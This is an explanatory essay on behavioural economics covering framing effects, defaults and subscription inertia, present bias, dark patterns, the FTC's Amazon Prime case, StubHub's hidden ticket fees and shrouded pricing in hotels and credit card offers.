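On this account, a frame works through a quirk in how people value outcomes. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, instead explain framing by what listeners can learn from a speaker's choice of words. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, because neither can be true without the other, but speakers have reasons for choosing one or the other. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information-equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. If the listener can learn something relevant, responding to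 the frame may be good reasoning.

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes experiments that tested whether speakers choose their wording in regular ways. In one, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83 per cent of people whose die had a single black side reported the number of black rolls. Only 36 per cent did so when their die had five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

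A listener can use this to infer which colour is rare. Suppose someone who cannot see the die thinks both kinds equally likely, and hears "black came up three times out of six". By Bayes' rule, the chance that black is the rare colour is 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 per cent. If the report is "white came up three times out of six", the chance is 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 per cent. The listener would therefore be wrong to treat the two reports alike, even though they describe the same six rolls.

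Listeners seem to make such inferences without trying. In another experiment, researchers gave participants a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full, and follow-up questions showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the task.

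Speakers' opinions affect their wording too. In an earlier study, people playing managers gave more money to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, both with the same success rate, and describe its record to a manager. Participants were much more likely to mention successes when the team was brilliant. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably suspect that the speaker thinks well of the team.

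These inferences can produce a framing effect even when everyone reads the same description. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated a basketball player more highly if he had "made 40% of shots" than if he had "missed 60%". A second group guessed how a typical player performs, and guessed lower if they had read "made" than if they had read "missed". A third group read the complete record, both made and missed, alongside one of those guesses, and their ratings differed in much the same way as the first group's. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores.

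### Where the second reading fits less well

There is good evidence that frames carry information when they describe a single quantity, such as the fat in beef or the shots a player makes, but the evidence is weaker for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the two programmes to a committee, and 81 per cent of those who favoured the sure programme wrote that it would save 200 people, compared with 48 per cent of those who favoured the gamble. But most people described the gamble in terms of both saving and dying, whichever programme they preferred. In the original problem, both programmes come in the same frame, so it is unclear why the word "saved" should lead people to favour one over the other. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established this.

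The physicians' choices also fit this reading poorly. If people rely on frames because they don't know what is normal, doctors should have relied on them less than patients did, just as the basketball enthusiasts relied on them less, but the doctors did not. Perhaps few of them knew the usual results of lung surgery, or perhaps they took the wording as a colleague's recommendation, but the result looks more like a quirk in how people value outcomes.

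McKenzie and colleagues also argue that someone who switches may have no settled preference between a sure rescue and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors, in which case neither choice is an error. Kahneman and Tversky had reported that people who notice their own inconsistency want to remove it. But when McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions of the disease problem, about a fifth switched, and on average those people rated switching as somewhat reasonable.

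An unsettled preference is convenient for anyone who wants to steer a choice, since there is little for the frame to overcome. It can also cost the chooser money, as Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated with two decisions presented together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73 per cent, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only 3 per cent did the opposite. Adding up each pair gives:

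- sure gain and risky loss: 25 per cent chance of winning $240, 75 per cent chance of losing $760
- risky gain and sure loss: 25 per cent chance of winning $250, 75 per cent chance of losing $750

The popular pair is $10 worse whatever happens. When another group saw the totals, all 86 people chose the better pair. McKenzie and colleagues agree that choosing the worse pair is an error but doubt that such cases are common outside the laboratory. Their doubt is less reassuring when somebody else decides which choices people see separately.

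### Counterfeiting an honest signal

If Sher and McKenzie are right about frames, a speaker can exploit them even when the listener reasons well. People normally mention success when they are impressed, so listeners have good reason to take the mention as a sign of approval. A salesperson who knows that a product is mediocre can fake that sign by quoting its success rate, much as a shop can fake a discount by inventing a "was" price. The buyer still makes a predictable error, by trusting a signal that is usually reliable.

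Ordinary people seem able to use framing to persuade without knowing prospect theory. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants told to persuade a listener to choose the sure programme in the disease problem were more likely to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved than participants told to argue for the gamble. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that the task was artificial.

Being good at detecting implied meanings does not protect people from the influence of wording, and may make them more susceptible to it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which present the two groups as equal but treat boys as the standard. Participants who did better on a separate test of detecting implied meanings were more likely to conclude that the group treated as the standard had more natural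 ability. Those who named such a sentence as the main influence on their judgement were less affected, but only when it involved a stereotype they might want to reject, so noticing the wording seems to help mainly when people also have a reason to distrust it.

The two explanations make different predictions when a listener knows that the frame was chosen at random. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I toss a coin to decide whether to give survival or death rates, and today it's survival." On Sher and McKenzie's account, a careful patient should ignore the wording, because nothing can be inferred from it. On prospect theory, the word "survival" still sets the reference point, so the framing effect should remain. If it did, it would be a bias even by Sher and McKenzie's standard.

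Most framing experiments choose the wording at random, but participants don't usually know this, so they may mistake the wording for a deliberate hint. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people. In some conditions, they made the speaker seem less free to choose a frame. This weakened the framing effect only occasionally, mainly when the same people saw both frames. In others, they made the speaker and listener competitors, which reduced the effect consistently.

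The first result suggests that people still respond to wording when it carries little information, although a speaker with less freedom still has some choice of words. The second is hard to explain if frames only shift a reference point, because the words were the same whoever spoke them. Frames probably both shift the reference point and lead people to infer something from the speaker's choice of words. People apparently consider whose side a speaker is on more readily than whether the speaker could choose the words, which gives an advantage to a persuader who seems to be on their side.

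### The surgeon's choice of words

Even a surgeon, who seems clearly on the patient's side, can use framing to steer a decision. Before operating on the lung cancer in McNeil and colleagues' study, a surgeon would have to explain the immediate risk, and could say either that 90 in 100 patients survive the operation or that ten die. Both statements are true, and a patient who heard neither would be uninformed, so the surgeon has to use some frame. But the surgeon could talk about survival to patients who, they think, should have surgery, and about deaths to those who should have radiation. Every patient would hear accurate figures, but the choice of figures would push each of them towards the treatment the surgeon prefers. Whether having to choose some wording excuses choosing it for this purpose is a separate moral question.

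Patients may be right to follow such a hint. McKenzie and colleagues asked people about a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80 per cent of patients or leaving 20 per cent sick. Although a pie chart showed that the results were the same, just over half thought patients would be best served by letting the doctor's wording influence their decision. The doctor's preference is worth knowing if it rests on experience and concern for the patient. But if the doctor favours an operation because it earns a fee, the patient hears the same words and draws the same conclusion, to the doctor's benefit.

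A surgeon who wants to inform rather than steer can say both that 90 patients in 100 live and that ten die. In the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared when the sure option stated both how many people would be saved and how many would die. The patient can then ask openly what the surgeon recommends and why.

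## Gym memberships and subscriptions that renew themselves

Anchors and frames influence people while they are making a choice. A default is the outcome a person gets by doing nothing, so it also affects people who never choose. Defaults work largely because of inertia, the tendency to leave things as they are. Some of the best-known research on defaults studied how to use inertia for people's benefit, but a firm can use it just as easily for profit.

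### Organ donors and pension savers

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation across Europe. In the four countries where people had to sign up as donors, between 4 and 28 per cent had done so. In the seven where the law presumed consent unless people objected, between 86 and almost 100 per cent counted as donors. The rate was 12 per cent in Germany, which required people to sign up, and 99.98 per cent in Austria, which presumed consent.

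Because countries differ in many ways, Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 per cent who stayed donors when that was the default and 79 per cent who chose to donate when they had to decide without a default. Most participants were apparently willing to donate, and the opt-in default understated how many.

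These figures measure consent, and most people who consent never become donors. After allowing for other differences between the countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donation by about 16 per cent, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Few people die in circumstances that allow donation, hospitals need the staff and equipment to use the organs, and doctors often still ask the family. The family learns little from the fact that a relative never objected, because the relative may never have heard of the rule. A default can thus create a record of consent when nobody has made a decision, which is a more serious problem when the record is a contract to pay $15 a month.

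Defaults can also change how much people save for retirement. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they declined, instead of asking them to sign up. Participation was 86 per cent under the new rule, compared with 49 per cent among similar employees hired under the old one. But most of those enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution of 3 per cent of pay and the default investment, a cautious money market fund. Hardly anyone had picked that combination under the old rule, and some employees would probably have saved more without the default.

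Automatic enrolment is a standard example of a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to improve decisions while leaving every option open. Employees who are automatically enrolled in a plan can leave whenever they like, and most people who pay for a subscription they don't use are also free to cancel it.

### Why people leave a default alone

Inertia describes what people do without explaining it. It has several possible causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

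| Cause | Why someone keeps an unwanted default | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Changing it takes more trouble than it seems worth | A simpler procedure |
| Present bias | The trouble comes now and the benefit later, so they put it off | A simpler procedure or a deadline |
| Inattention | They have forgotten about it or never noticed it | A reminder |
| Implied recommendation | They take it as advice from someone who knows better | An honest account of who chose it and why |

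Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested the last of these in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006). Participants who imagined setting a donation policy were more likely to make donation the default if they thought people ought to be donors. Other participants, who learned only which default the policymakers had chosen, used it to infer the policymakers' views. A default, like a frame, can reveal what the person who chose it thinks. An employee who keeps the 3 per cent contribution may assume that someone in the pensions office judged it a suitable rate. This explanation fits subscriptions less well, because few people take a streaming service's automatic renewal as expert advice.

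The remaining causes are hard for an observer to tell apart when a contract renews itself, because a customer who dreads the cancellation form and one who has forgotten the contract both keep paying. Ericson points out in *When Consumers Do Not Make an Active Decision* that the effort of acting and the psychological causes of inaction have different effects when a contract lapses unless the customer renews it. A customer who finds renewal a chore will still do it for a service they value enough, while one who forgets may lose a service they would gladly have paid for.

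### Seventeen dollars a visit

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006), the best-known study of people paying for a service they barely use, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17. With a ten-visit pass, they could have paid $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, they gave up an average of $600 in savings.

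At $70 a month, a member has to go at least seven times for the flat fee to match the price of a pay-per-visit pass. In a small survey, club members expected to go about nine and a half times a month, which would have made the flat fee the cheaper choice. Members actually went less than half that often.

The members were also slow to leave. The clubs sold a monthly contract, which renewed automatically until the member cancelled, and a cheaper annual one, which ended unless the member renewed it. Monthly members paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a year at the start. On average, monthly members cancelled more than two full months after their last visit and paid nearly $190 in fees for that period.

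Other explanations could account for part of this. DellaVigna and Malmendier name pressure from sales staff as one of the leading alternatives. People who know they are lazy might also reasonably choose a flat fee to push themselves to exercise, since each extra visit is then free. But this motive would not explain why people keep paying for months after they have stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier's preferred explanation is that members are impatient but wrongly expect to be more patient in future, which would account for both the optimistic forecasts and the late cancellations.

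### A cancellation that is always due next month

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now over all those that arrive later. Economists usually write it with two numbers, β (beta) and δ (delta). If *u*₀ is how good or bad today is, *u*₁ how good or bad next month is, and so on, a person judges a plan today by

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

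The number δ, slightly below 1, represents ordinary patience. It reduces the weight a person gives each month by the same proportion relative to the month before. A second number, β, reduces the weight of everything after today once more. A β below 1 produces present bias, so a chore seems worse when it falls due than it did a month earlier. There is no present bias when β equals 1.

Suppose that a subscription nobody in the household uses costs $15 a month, and that cancelling it is a nuisance equivalent to losing $25. Cancelling today avoids next month's payment. Let β be 0.6, and let δ be 1, since ordinary impatience hardly matters over a few months. The subscriber then compares the following costs:

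| Plan | Cost as it feels today |
|---|---|
| Cancel today | $25 |
| Cancel next month | 0.6 × ($15 + $25) = $24 |
| Cancel in two months | 0.6 × ($30 + $25) = $33 |

Cancelling next month looks best by a dollar, so the subscriber sincerely decides to do that. A month later the nuisance is immediate again and the three figures are the same, so cancelling next month looks best again. After a year the subscriber has paid $180 to avoid a $25 nuisance, without ever deciding to keep the subscription. With a β of 1, cancelling next month would have cost $40, so the subscriber would have cancelled on the first day.

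The delay continues only because the subscriber believes each time that they will cancel next month. Someone who expects to put it off again knows that if they don't cancel today, they realistically won't cancel for at least two months. Waiting that long feels like a $33 cost, so they cancel today. Economists call people who foresee their own present bias "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive."

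The same arithmetic gives a firm a reason to make leaving unpleasant. If *c* is the nuisance of cancelling and *f* the monthly fee, a naive subscriber puts it off whenever *c* is greater than β(*f* + *c*), or

*f* < *c*(1 − β) ÷ β

With a β of 0.6, the subscriber will tolerate a fee of up to two-thirds of the nuisance, or $16.67 in this example. If the firm doubles the nuisance to $50, it can charge up to $33.33 for a service the subscriber doesn't want. *Automatic-renewal contracts with heterogeneous consumer inertia* cites a 2004 paper in which DellaVigna and Malmendier worked out how firms can design renewal terms around customers who are overconfident in this way.

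### When the card expires

Ideally, researchers would measure how much money firms make from such customers by making every subscriber decide afresh whether to stay. Banks unintentionally prompt a similar decision when they replace a credit or debit card, because the subscription's payments fail and the customer has to supply new card details or let the service go. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment records to track subscriptions to ten popular services in the months when cards were replaced. Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, reports from an earlier version of the study that cancellations rose from 2 per cent in a typical month to at least 8 per cent in those months.

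A chart in NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* shows that subscriptions fell sharply when customers' cards were replaced after a year, then declined at the same rate as before. Many of those who left would apparently have kept paying for a good while. If card replacement had only hastened cancellations that were about to happen anyway, unusually few people would have cancelled in the following months.

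Einav and colleagues then estimated how much sellers would earn if nothing kept customers from cancelling. They used one model in which customers fail to pay attention and another in which customers find switching burdensome. They concluded that, for a given group of initial subscribers, these obstacles roughly double sellers' revenue on average.

A replaced card is an imperfect test of whether people want a service, because entering new card details is also a chore. Some who dropped out may have valued the service but never got round to restoring it. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but notes that both renewing and cancelling can take effort. The calculation also treats the number of initial subscribers as fixed, but if people foresee the trap, some will never sign up.

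### Readers who saw it coming

In an experiment reported in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) offered more than a million readers of a European newspaper a cheap or free trial lasting two or four weeks. Some trials turned into full-price subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended automatically and the reader could subscribe the next time they reached the paywall. The researchers varied the price and length of the trial separately, so they could isolate the effect of the renewal rule.

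Many readers who accepted the self-renewing trial stayed subscribed by doing nothing, and the newspaper gained from this in the short run. But automatic renewal cut the number of readers who took the trial by 35 per cent. Over 20 months, it left the newspaper with 23 per cent fewer subscribers in total than it would have had without it. Miller and colleagues conclude that most readers knew they were prone to inertia. Some may instead have disliked a firm that would make such an offer, although they too were protecting themselves.

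The two studies are compatible because the card records show how much firms earn from inertia among people who have already subscribed, while the newspaper experiment also counts the customers whom automatic renewal drives away. A firm that considers only existing subscribers will overestimate what automatic renewal is worth. It may never discover the mistake, because its accounts show the extra payments within weeks but don't show the customers who stayed away. If the newspaper had compared the two offers after only a month or two, it might well have kept the wrong one.

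Foresight protects people only if they know that a subscription will renew. The newspaper's readers could read the terms and refuse. A firm that wants to profit from inertia without losing wary customers has an incentive to make the terms hard to notice or the option to refuse hard to find.

### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, to the operator's benefit. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well such designs work on a broad sample of American adults. As Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains, participants took what they thought was a privacy survey. At the end, they were told they would receive a data protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee, unless they declined. The plan did not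 exist, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

In the control version, people could accept or decline. The mild version had an accept button marked "recommended" and another button for "other options". People who chose the second had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline had to sit through screens about identity theft, which a timer stopped them from skipping, and then answer a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator.

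| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the last two columns implies that more than one in ten people abandoned the aggressive version, compared with a few per cent for the mild one. People who stayed were also angrier than those shown the mild version. The University of Chicago Law School emphasises that the mild version more than doubled sign-ups while provoking less backlash, so a firm that cares about its reputation may do best with a design that customers barely resent.

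Raising the fee from $2.99 to $8.99 a month had no clear effect on how many people accepted. In a second experiment, the most effective techniques were hiding information in small print, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse. Messages urging people to act immediately backfired.

Less educated participants were more likely to accept the plan when shown the dark patterns, most clearly in the mild version. In the control group, education had no significant relation to acceptance. If better-educated people had simply wanted the plan less, the difference should have appeared there too.

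The participants were finishing a survey, and most presumably wanted to get to the end. They had no product to look forward to and could tell themselves they would cancel before the free period ran out. The exact rates may therefore not carry over to a shop. But the experiment shows that the design caused the extra acceptances, which is rarely as clear in a lawsuit against a real company.

### Leaving Amazon Prime

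In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming video. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their knowledge and then obstructed those who tried to leave. Before checkout, shoppers saw a page with a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime trial, which turned into a paid subscription. To decline, shoppers had to find a small link saying they did not want fast, free shipping.

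Joining took one or two clicks. From 2016 until about April 2023, leaving by computer took at least six:

1. Open the Prime page, the eleventh item in the third column of an account menu.
2. Click "Manage Membership".
3. Click "End Membership", which did not end the membership but opened a page about its benefits.
4. Click "Continue to Cancel", which led to offers of other payment plans and discounts.
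5. Click "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. Click "End Now", the last of five buttons on the final page.

Most of the other buttons and links took the customer out of the process without cancelling the membership. Cancelling on a phone took eight clicks. The company internally called the process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The process added to the nuisance *c* in the formula above. It may also have misled people who weren't procrastinating, since an internal working group reported that some customers stopped partway through, believing they had already cancelled.

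How well the process worked is less clear. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that, according to leaked documents, cancellations fell by 14 per cent after Amazon introduced it. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the process may not explain the whole drop. The FTC had figures on how many people started to cancel and didn't finish, but the public version of the complaint omits them.

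The complaint is much more informative about intent. Amazon's researchers had been reporting accidental sign-ups since 2016. In 2018 they tested a clearer page, with a button that said "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and a plain "No Thanks", and sign-ups fell. The agenda for a meeting that September included the question of how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The Prime department, which Amazon judged by subscriber numbers, opposed the changes, while the design researchers, whom it judged partly by how many customer frustrations they removed, supported them. In 2019 a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups".

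In September 2020 Amazon made the page clearer, with a visible price and a proper button for refusing. Subscriber numbers fell again, and Prime looked likely to miss its financial targets. In December two other executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, decided to restore the old design permanently. In a draft memo from about this time, designers and researchers described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users".

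Some of the customers lost when sign-ups fell may have wanted Prime and overlooked a button less vivid than the offer of free shipping. But Amazon had surveyed people who cancelled, and some said they had never meant to join. Whoever first wrote "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" may only have been trying to sell a delivery service, and the wording may have survived because it did well in tests. According to the FTC, by December 2020 the executives knew why it did well and chose to go back to it.

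Amazon denied the allegations. On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that the company had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms of Prime. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) notes that the judge did not decide whether the cancellation process was simple enough, leaving that question for the trial. The jury never decided it, because the parties settled on 25 September, three days after the trial began. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), neither Amazon nor its executives admitted guilt.

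Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The refunds average about $43 for each of the 35 million people who, by the FTC's estimate, had joined unwillingly or had trouble leaving. That is less than three months of Prime at $14.99. The full $2.5 billion is a tenth of the yearly revenue from Prime fees, which the complaint put at $25 billion. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. The company said these terms largely matched what it already did, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*.

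The refunds also depended on a default. Amazon paid some customers automatically from November 2025, but others had to file a claim by July 2026. By September 2026 it had issued just over $845 million. That month the FTC (2026) announced further payments under a revised court order. Lake explains in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that the order extends refunds to millions more people who made little use of Prime and raises the maximum refund from $51 to $200, although the extra money is not guaranteed. Customers no longer have to file a claim, but a payment expires if they do nothing with it for 60 days.

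## Ticket and card fees that buyers notice late

In drip pricing, a seller advertises a base price and adds compulsory fees later in the purchase, often on the last screen. Someone buying a concert ticket online looks at the price several times and sees the full amount before paying, but the seller can still profit from the order in which the numbers appear.

### StubHub's experiment

StubHub, an American website for reselling concert and sports tickets, has measured the value of drip pricing, in which a seller reveals fees late in a purchase. Resellers set a list price, and StubHub added a buyer's fee, which was about 15 per cent in 2015. Before 2014 it showed the fee only at the checkout, as Ticketmaster and other sites did. In January 2014 it began including the fee in every price from the first page. In August 2015 it tested a return to showing the fee at the checkout.

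*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment in which StubHub randomly divided several million American visitors into two groups over about ten days. One group saw full prices from the start, and the other saw list prices until checkout. Both groups chose from the same tickets at the same final prices.

| Outcome | Late-fee group compared with up-front group |
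|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | 21% higher |
| Chance of buying at least once | 14% higher |
| Spending per buyer | 5% higher |

Buyers spent more because they chose better seats. With a 15% fee, someone with a $100 budget can afford a ticket listed at about $87. If they see only list prices and pick a $100 ticket, they end up paying $115. A percentage fee also adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so hiding it makes the front rows look like better value. Buyers who saw the fee late were more likely to choose rows A to D.

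Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 per cent of the extra revenue to these more expensive tickets. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also drew in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. These buyers presumably chose cheaper seats, which lowered the group's average price.

On 1 September 2015, StubHub began hiding fees until checkout across its whole site. Resellers responded by listing more front-row tickets. The share of list prices ending in .00 or .99 also rose by about five percentage points, presumably because buyers now saw the list price first.

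An earlier StubHub test suggests that people weren't simply reacting to something unfamiliar. In 2012, when StubHub normally showed fees late, it displayed full prices for 33 of 99 soccer matches. People were about 13 per cent less likely to buy tickets for those matches. That gap could have arisen by chance (p = 0.076), but it is close to the later result, even though full prices were the unfamiliar format in 2012.

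### Missing a fee and meeting it too late

Fees shown late in a purchase could raise spending in two ways. Buyers may overlook the fee or fail to allow for it, or they may notice it only after choosing a seat, when giving up the seat feels like a loss and starting again is a chore. A warning at checkout would help buyers who had missed the fee, but it would come too late for those who had already committed to a seat.

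Many visitors who first saw the fee at the checkout seem not to have expected it. Only 19 per cent of them bought a ticket, compared with 33 per cent of those who reached the checkout after seeing full prices throughout. The group shown the fee late still bought more tickets overall because many more of them reached the checkout.

Surprise alone doesn't explain the difference in spending between the two groups, because buyers who found the full price too high could have left or looked for a cheaper seat. Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee group went back to the listings. Those who did found the same incomplete prices, so they had to add the fee in their heads or take each ticket to the checkout to learn its cost. Blake and colleagues suppose that some people paid because they didn't want to lose the seat they had chosen, and others because searching again was too much trouble. The data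 don't show how many people paid for each reason.

Experience with the site protected buyers only a little. Late fees raised spending by 15 per cent among people who had visited at least ten times, compared with about 22 per cent among newcomers. This gap may reflect other differences, such as frequent visitors being richer. A better test of learning came after 1 September, when everyone saw late fees. Buyers who had already seen them in the experiment spent as much as buyers seeing them for the first time.

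There is also no sign that buyers punished StubHub for showing fees late. Among people who bought during the experiment, those who had been shown the fees late were slightly more likely to return within a year. StubHub's visitors learned the full terms only after putting in some effort, unlike the newspaper readers who were offered an automatically renewing trial.

Revealing fees late does not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a large German cinema, which revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at the checkout. More people began to buy tickets, but more gave up when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. Someone who wants to see a particular film has few alternatives to compare, so perhaps an unexpected surcharge is easier to judge at a cinema than on a site with hundreds of different seats.

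### Why an honest rival may not win

Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought their printer, even though ink costs ten times as much as the machine over the printer's life. Economists had good reasons to expect competition to expose such hidden costs. An honest seller should be able to advertise its competitors' hidden fees and take their customers. Fully rational buyers would also assume that any hidden price is high, so a seller with moderate fees would gain by publishing them, and eventually every seller would have to.

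Gabaix and Laibson's explanation concerns extras that a careful customer can avoid, such as parking or telephone calls at a hotel. In a variation on their example, a room costs a hotel $100 to provide, and the extras cost it nothing. Half the guests overlook the extras when they book and end up spending $40 on them, so the hotel earns an average of $20 per guest on top of the room price. Hotels compete for this money by cutting their room prices to $80, at which they just break even. Attentive guests foresee the charges and avoid them, for instance by taking a taxi instead of parking a car. In this example, the inconvenience is as bad for them as paying $10.

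| Guest | Room | Extras or inconvenience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, hotel with hidden charges | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Attentive, hotel with hidden charges | $80 | $10 | $90 |
| Anyone, honest hotel with free extras | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose an honest hotel advertises a warning about its rivals' charges. An inattentive guest who takes in the warning could save $20 by moving to the honest hotel, but could save $30 by staying at the rival and avoiding the extras. The honest hotel has paid to teach people how to get a bargain from its competitor. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

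The hotel with hidden charges has no reason to teach its guests to avoid them either. It makes $20 on each inattentive guest and loses $20 on each attentive one, so it makes $40 less for every guest who learns to avoid the extras. It would turn attentive guests away if it could, but it usually cannot identify them when they book.

The general condition follows from the attentive guest's choice. Let *s* be the share of inattentive guests, *F* the most a hotel can charge for the extras, and *e* the cost of avoiding them. Competition lowers the room price by *s* × *F*, and the attentive guest gives up *e* to benefit from it. Hidden charges can therefore survive when *s* × *F* is greater than *e*, or

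*s* > *e* ÷ *F*

In the example, *e* ÷ *F* is 10 ÷ 40, so hotels can keep charges hidden if more than a quarter of guests are inattentive. If only a fifth were inattentive, the room price would fall only to $92. Attentive guests would then pay $102 in total, and the honest hotel could attract them at $100. In the model, hotels then publish their charges, with the room at $90 and the extras at $10, and every guest pays $100. A legal limit on the charges can also lead hotels to publish them. With a maximum of $15, hiding the charges would be profitable only if more than two-thirds of guests were inattentive.

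Hidden charges are harder to sustain when customers learn from paying them. Suppose customers face the same avoidable fee twelve times, as they might with a bank account, and inattentive ones catch on after paying it six times. The share of customers who must be inattentive for the fee to stay hidden then doubles, from a quarter to a half. If they catch on after three payments, that share reaches 100 per cent and the fee can no longer stay hidden. But learning is limited because new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees.

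Unlike the fee in the hotel example, StubHub's fee can't be avoided. The model also covers compulsory fees, and a seller that advertises the full price still gains no advantage. If every guest had to pay a $40 fee on arrival, competition would push the advertised room price down to $60, and everyone would pay $100. A hotel that advertised $100 would save attentive guests nothing, and it would look $40 more expensive to anyone who compared only advertised prices.

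StubHub had shown full prices from the start for twenty months, which put it in roughly the same position as that hotel. It then went back to showing fees late in the purchase. Its experiment compared only people who were already on StubHub, so it could not show how many customers full prices had attracted from other sites.

### What competition can prevent

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007), also coauthored by David Laibson, seems to point the other way. It proves that competition protects people whose preferences change over time from many forms of exploitation. Such people are in principle open to a Dutch book, a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off although they accept each trade when it comes. For example, someone might pay a dollar in the morning to exchange one thing for another, and a dollar in the evening to change back. A monopolist could keep taking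 their two dollars, but in a competitive market another trader would offer the same exchanges for less, and the profit would disappear.

This protection has limits. An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), found that once trading has costs, people can plausibly fall into a Dutch book, but only if they are wrong about their own future behaviour. The inattentive hotel guest is wrong in this way, and the nuisance of changing hotels after arrival is a trading cost. A subscriber with present bias, who expects to cancel next month, is also wrong about their future behaviour.

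In the hotel example, competition eliminates the hotel's profit, but the inattentive guest still pays $30 more than the attentive one. Most of that money subsidizes other guests' cheap rooms, so the arrangement is popular with the people who understand it best.

### Card offers for different households

Late fees on credit cards are avoidable, as in the hotel model. Cardholders who always pay on time get free credit and reward points, partly at the expense of those who don't. *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (Ru and Schoar, 2020) studied more than 1.3 million card offers that American households received by post between 1999 and 2016. A market-research firm pays a panel of households to hand over these letters. Ru and Schoar used software to record each card's terms, the page they appeared on and their type size.

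The main analysis stops in 2007, before the financial crisis and a reform of card regulation. Every offer with air miles or cash back mentioned the reward on the front page, counting the envelope as part of that page. Only 6 per cent mentioned the late fee there, and those fees tended to be lower than the rest.

The letters also varied with education. The table compares offers to people who had graduate degrees and people who had not finished high school, after adjusting for income and other characteristics.

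| Feature of the offer | Average | Difference for people with graduate degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Low opening interest rate | 44% of offers | 4.8 percentage points less common |
| Late fee | $33.19 | $0.65 lower |
| Fee for exceeding the credit limit | $30.16 | $1.18 lower |
| Late fee mentioned on the front page | 6% of offers | 2.6 percentage points more common |

The differences in fees are small, but less educated people received offers with more tempting opening terms and slightly worse later ones, which were harder to find in their letters. Their letters also used simpler language on the front page and more complicated language on the back, where most of the costs were listed. The pattern held among offers from the same bank.

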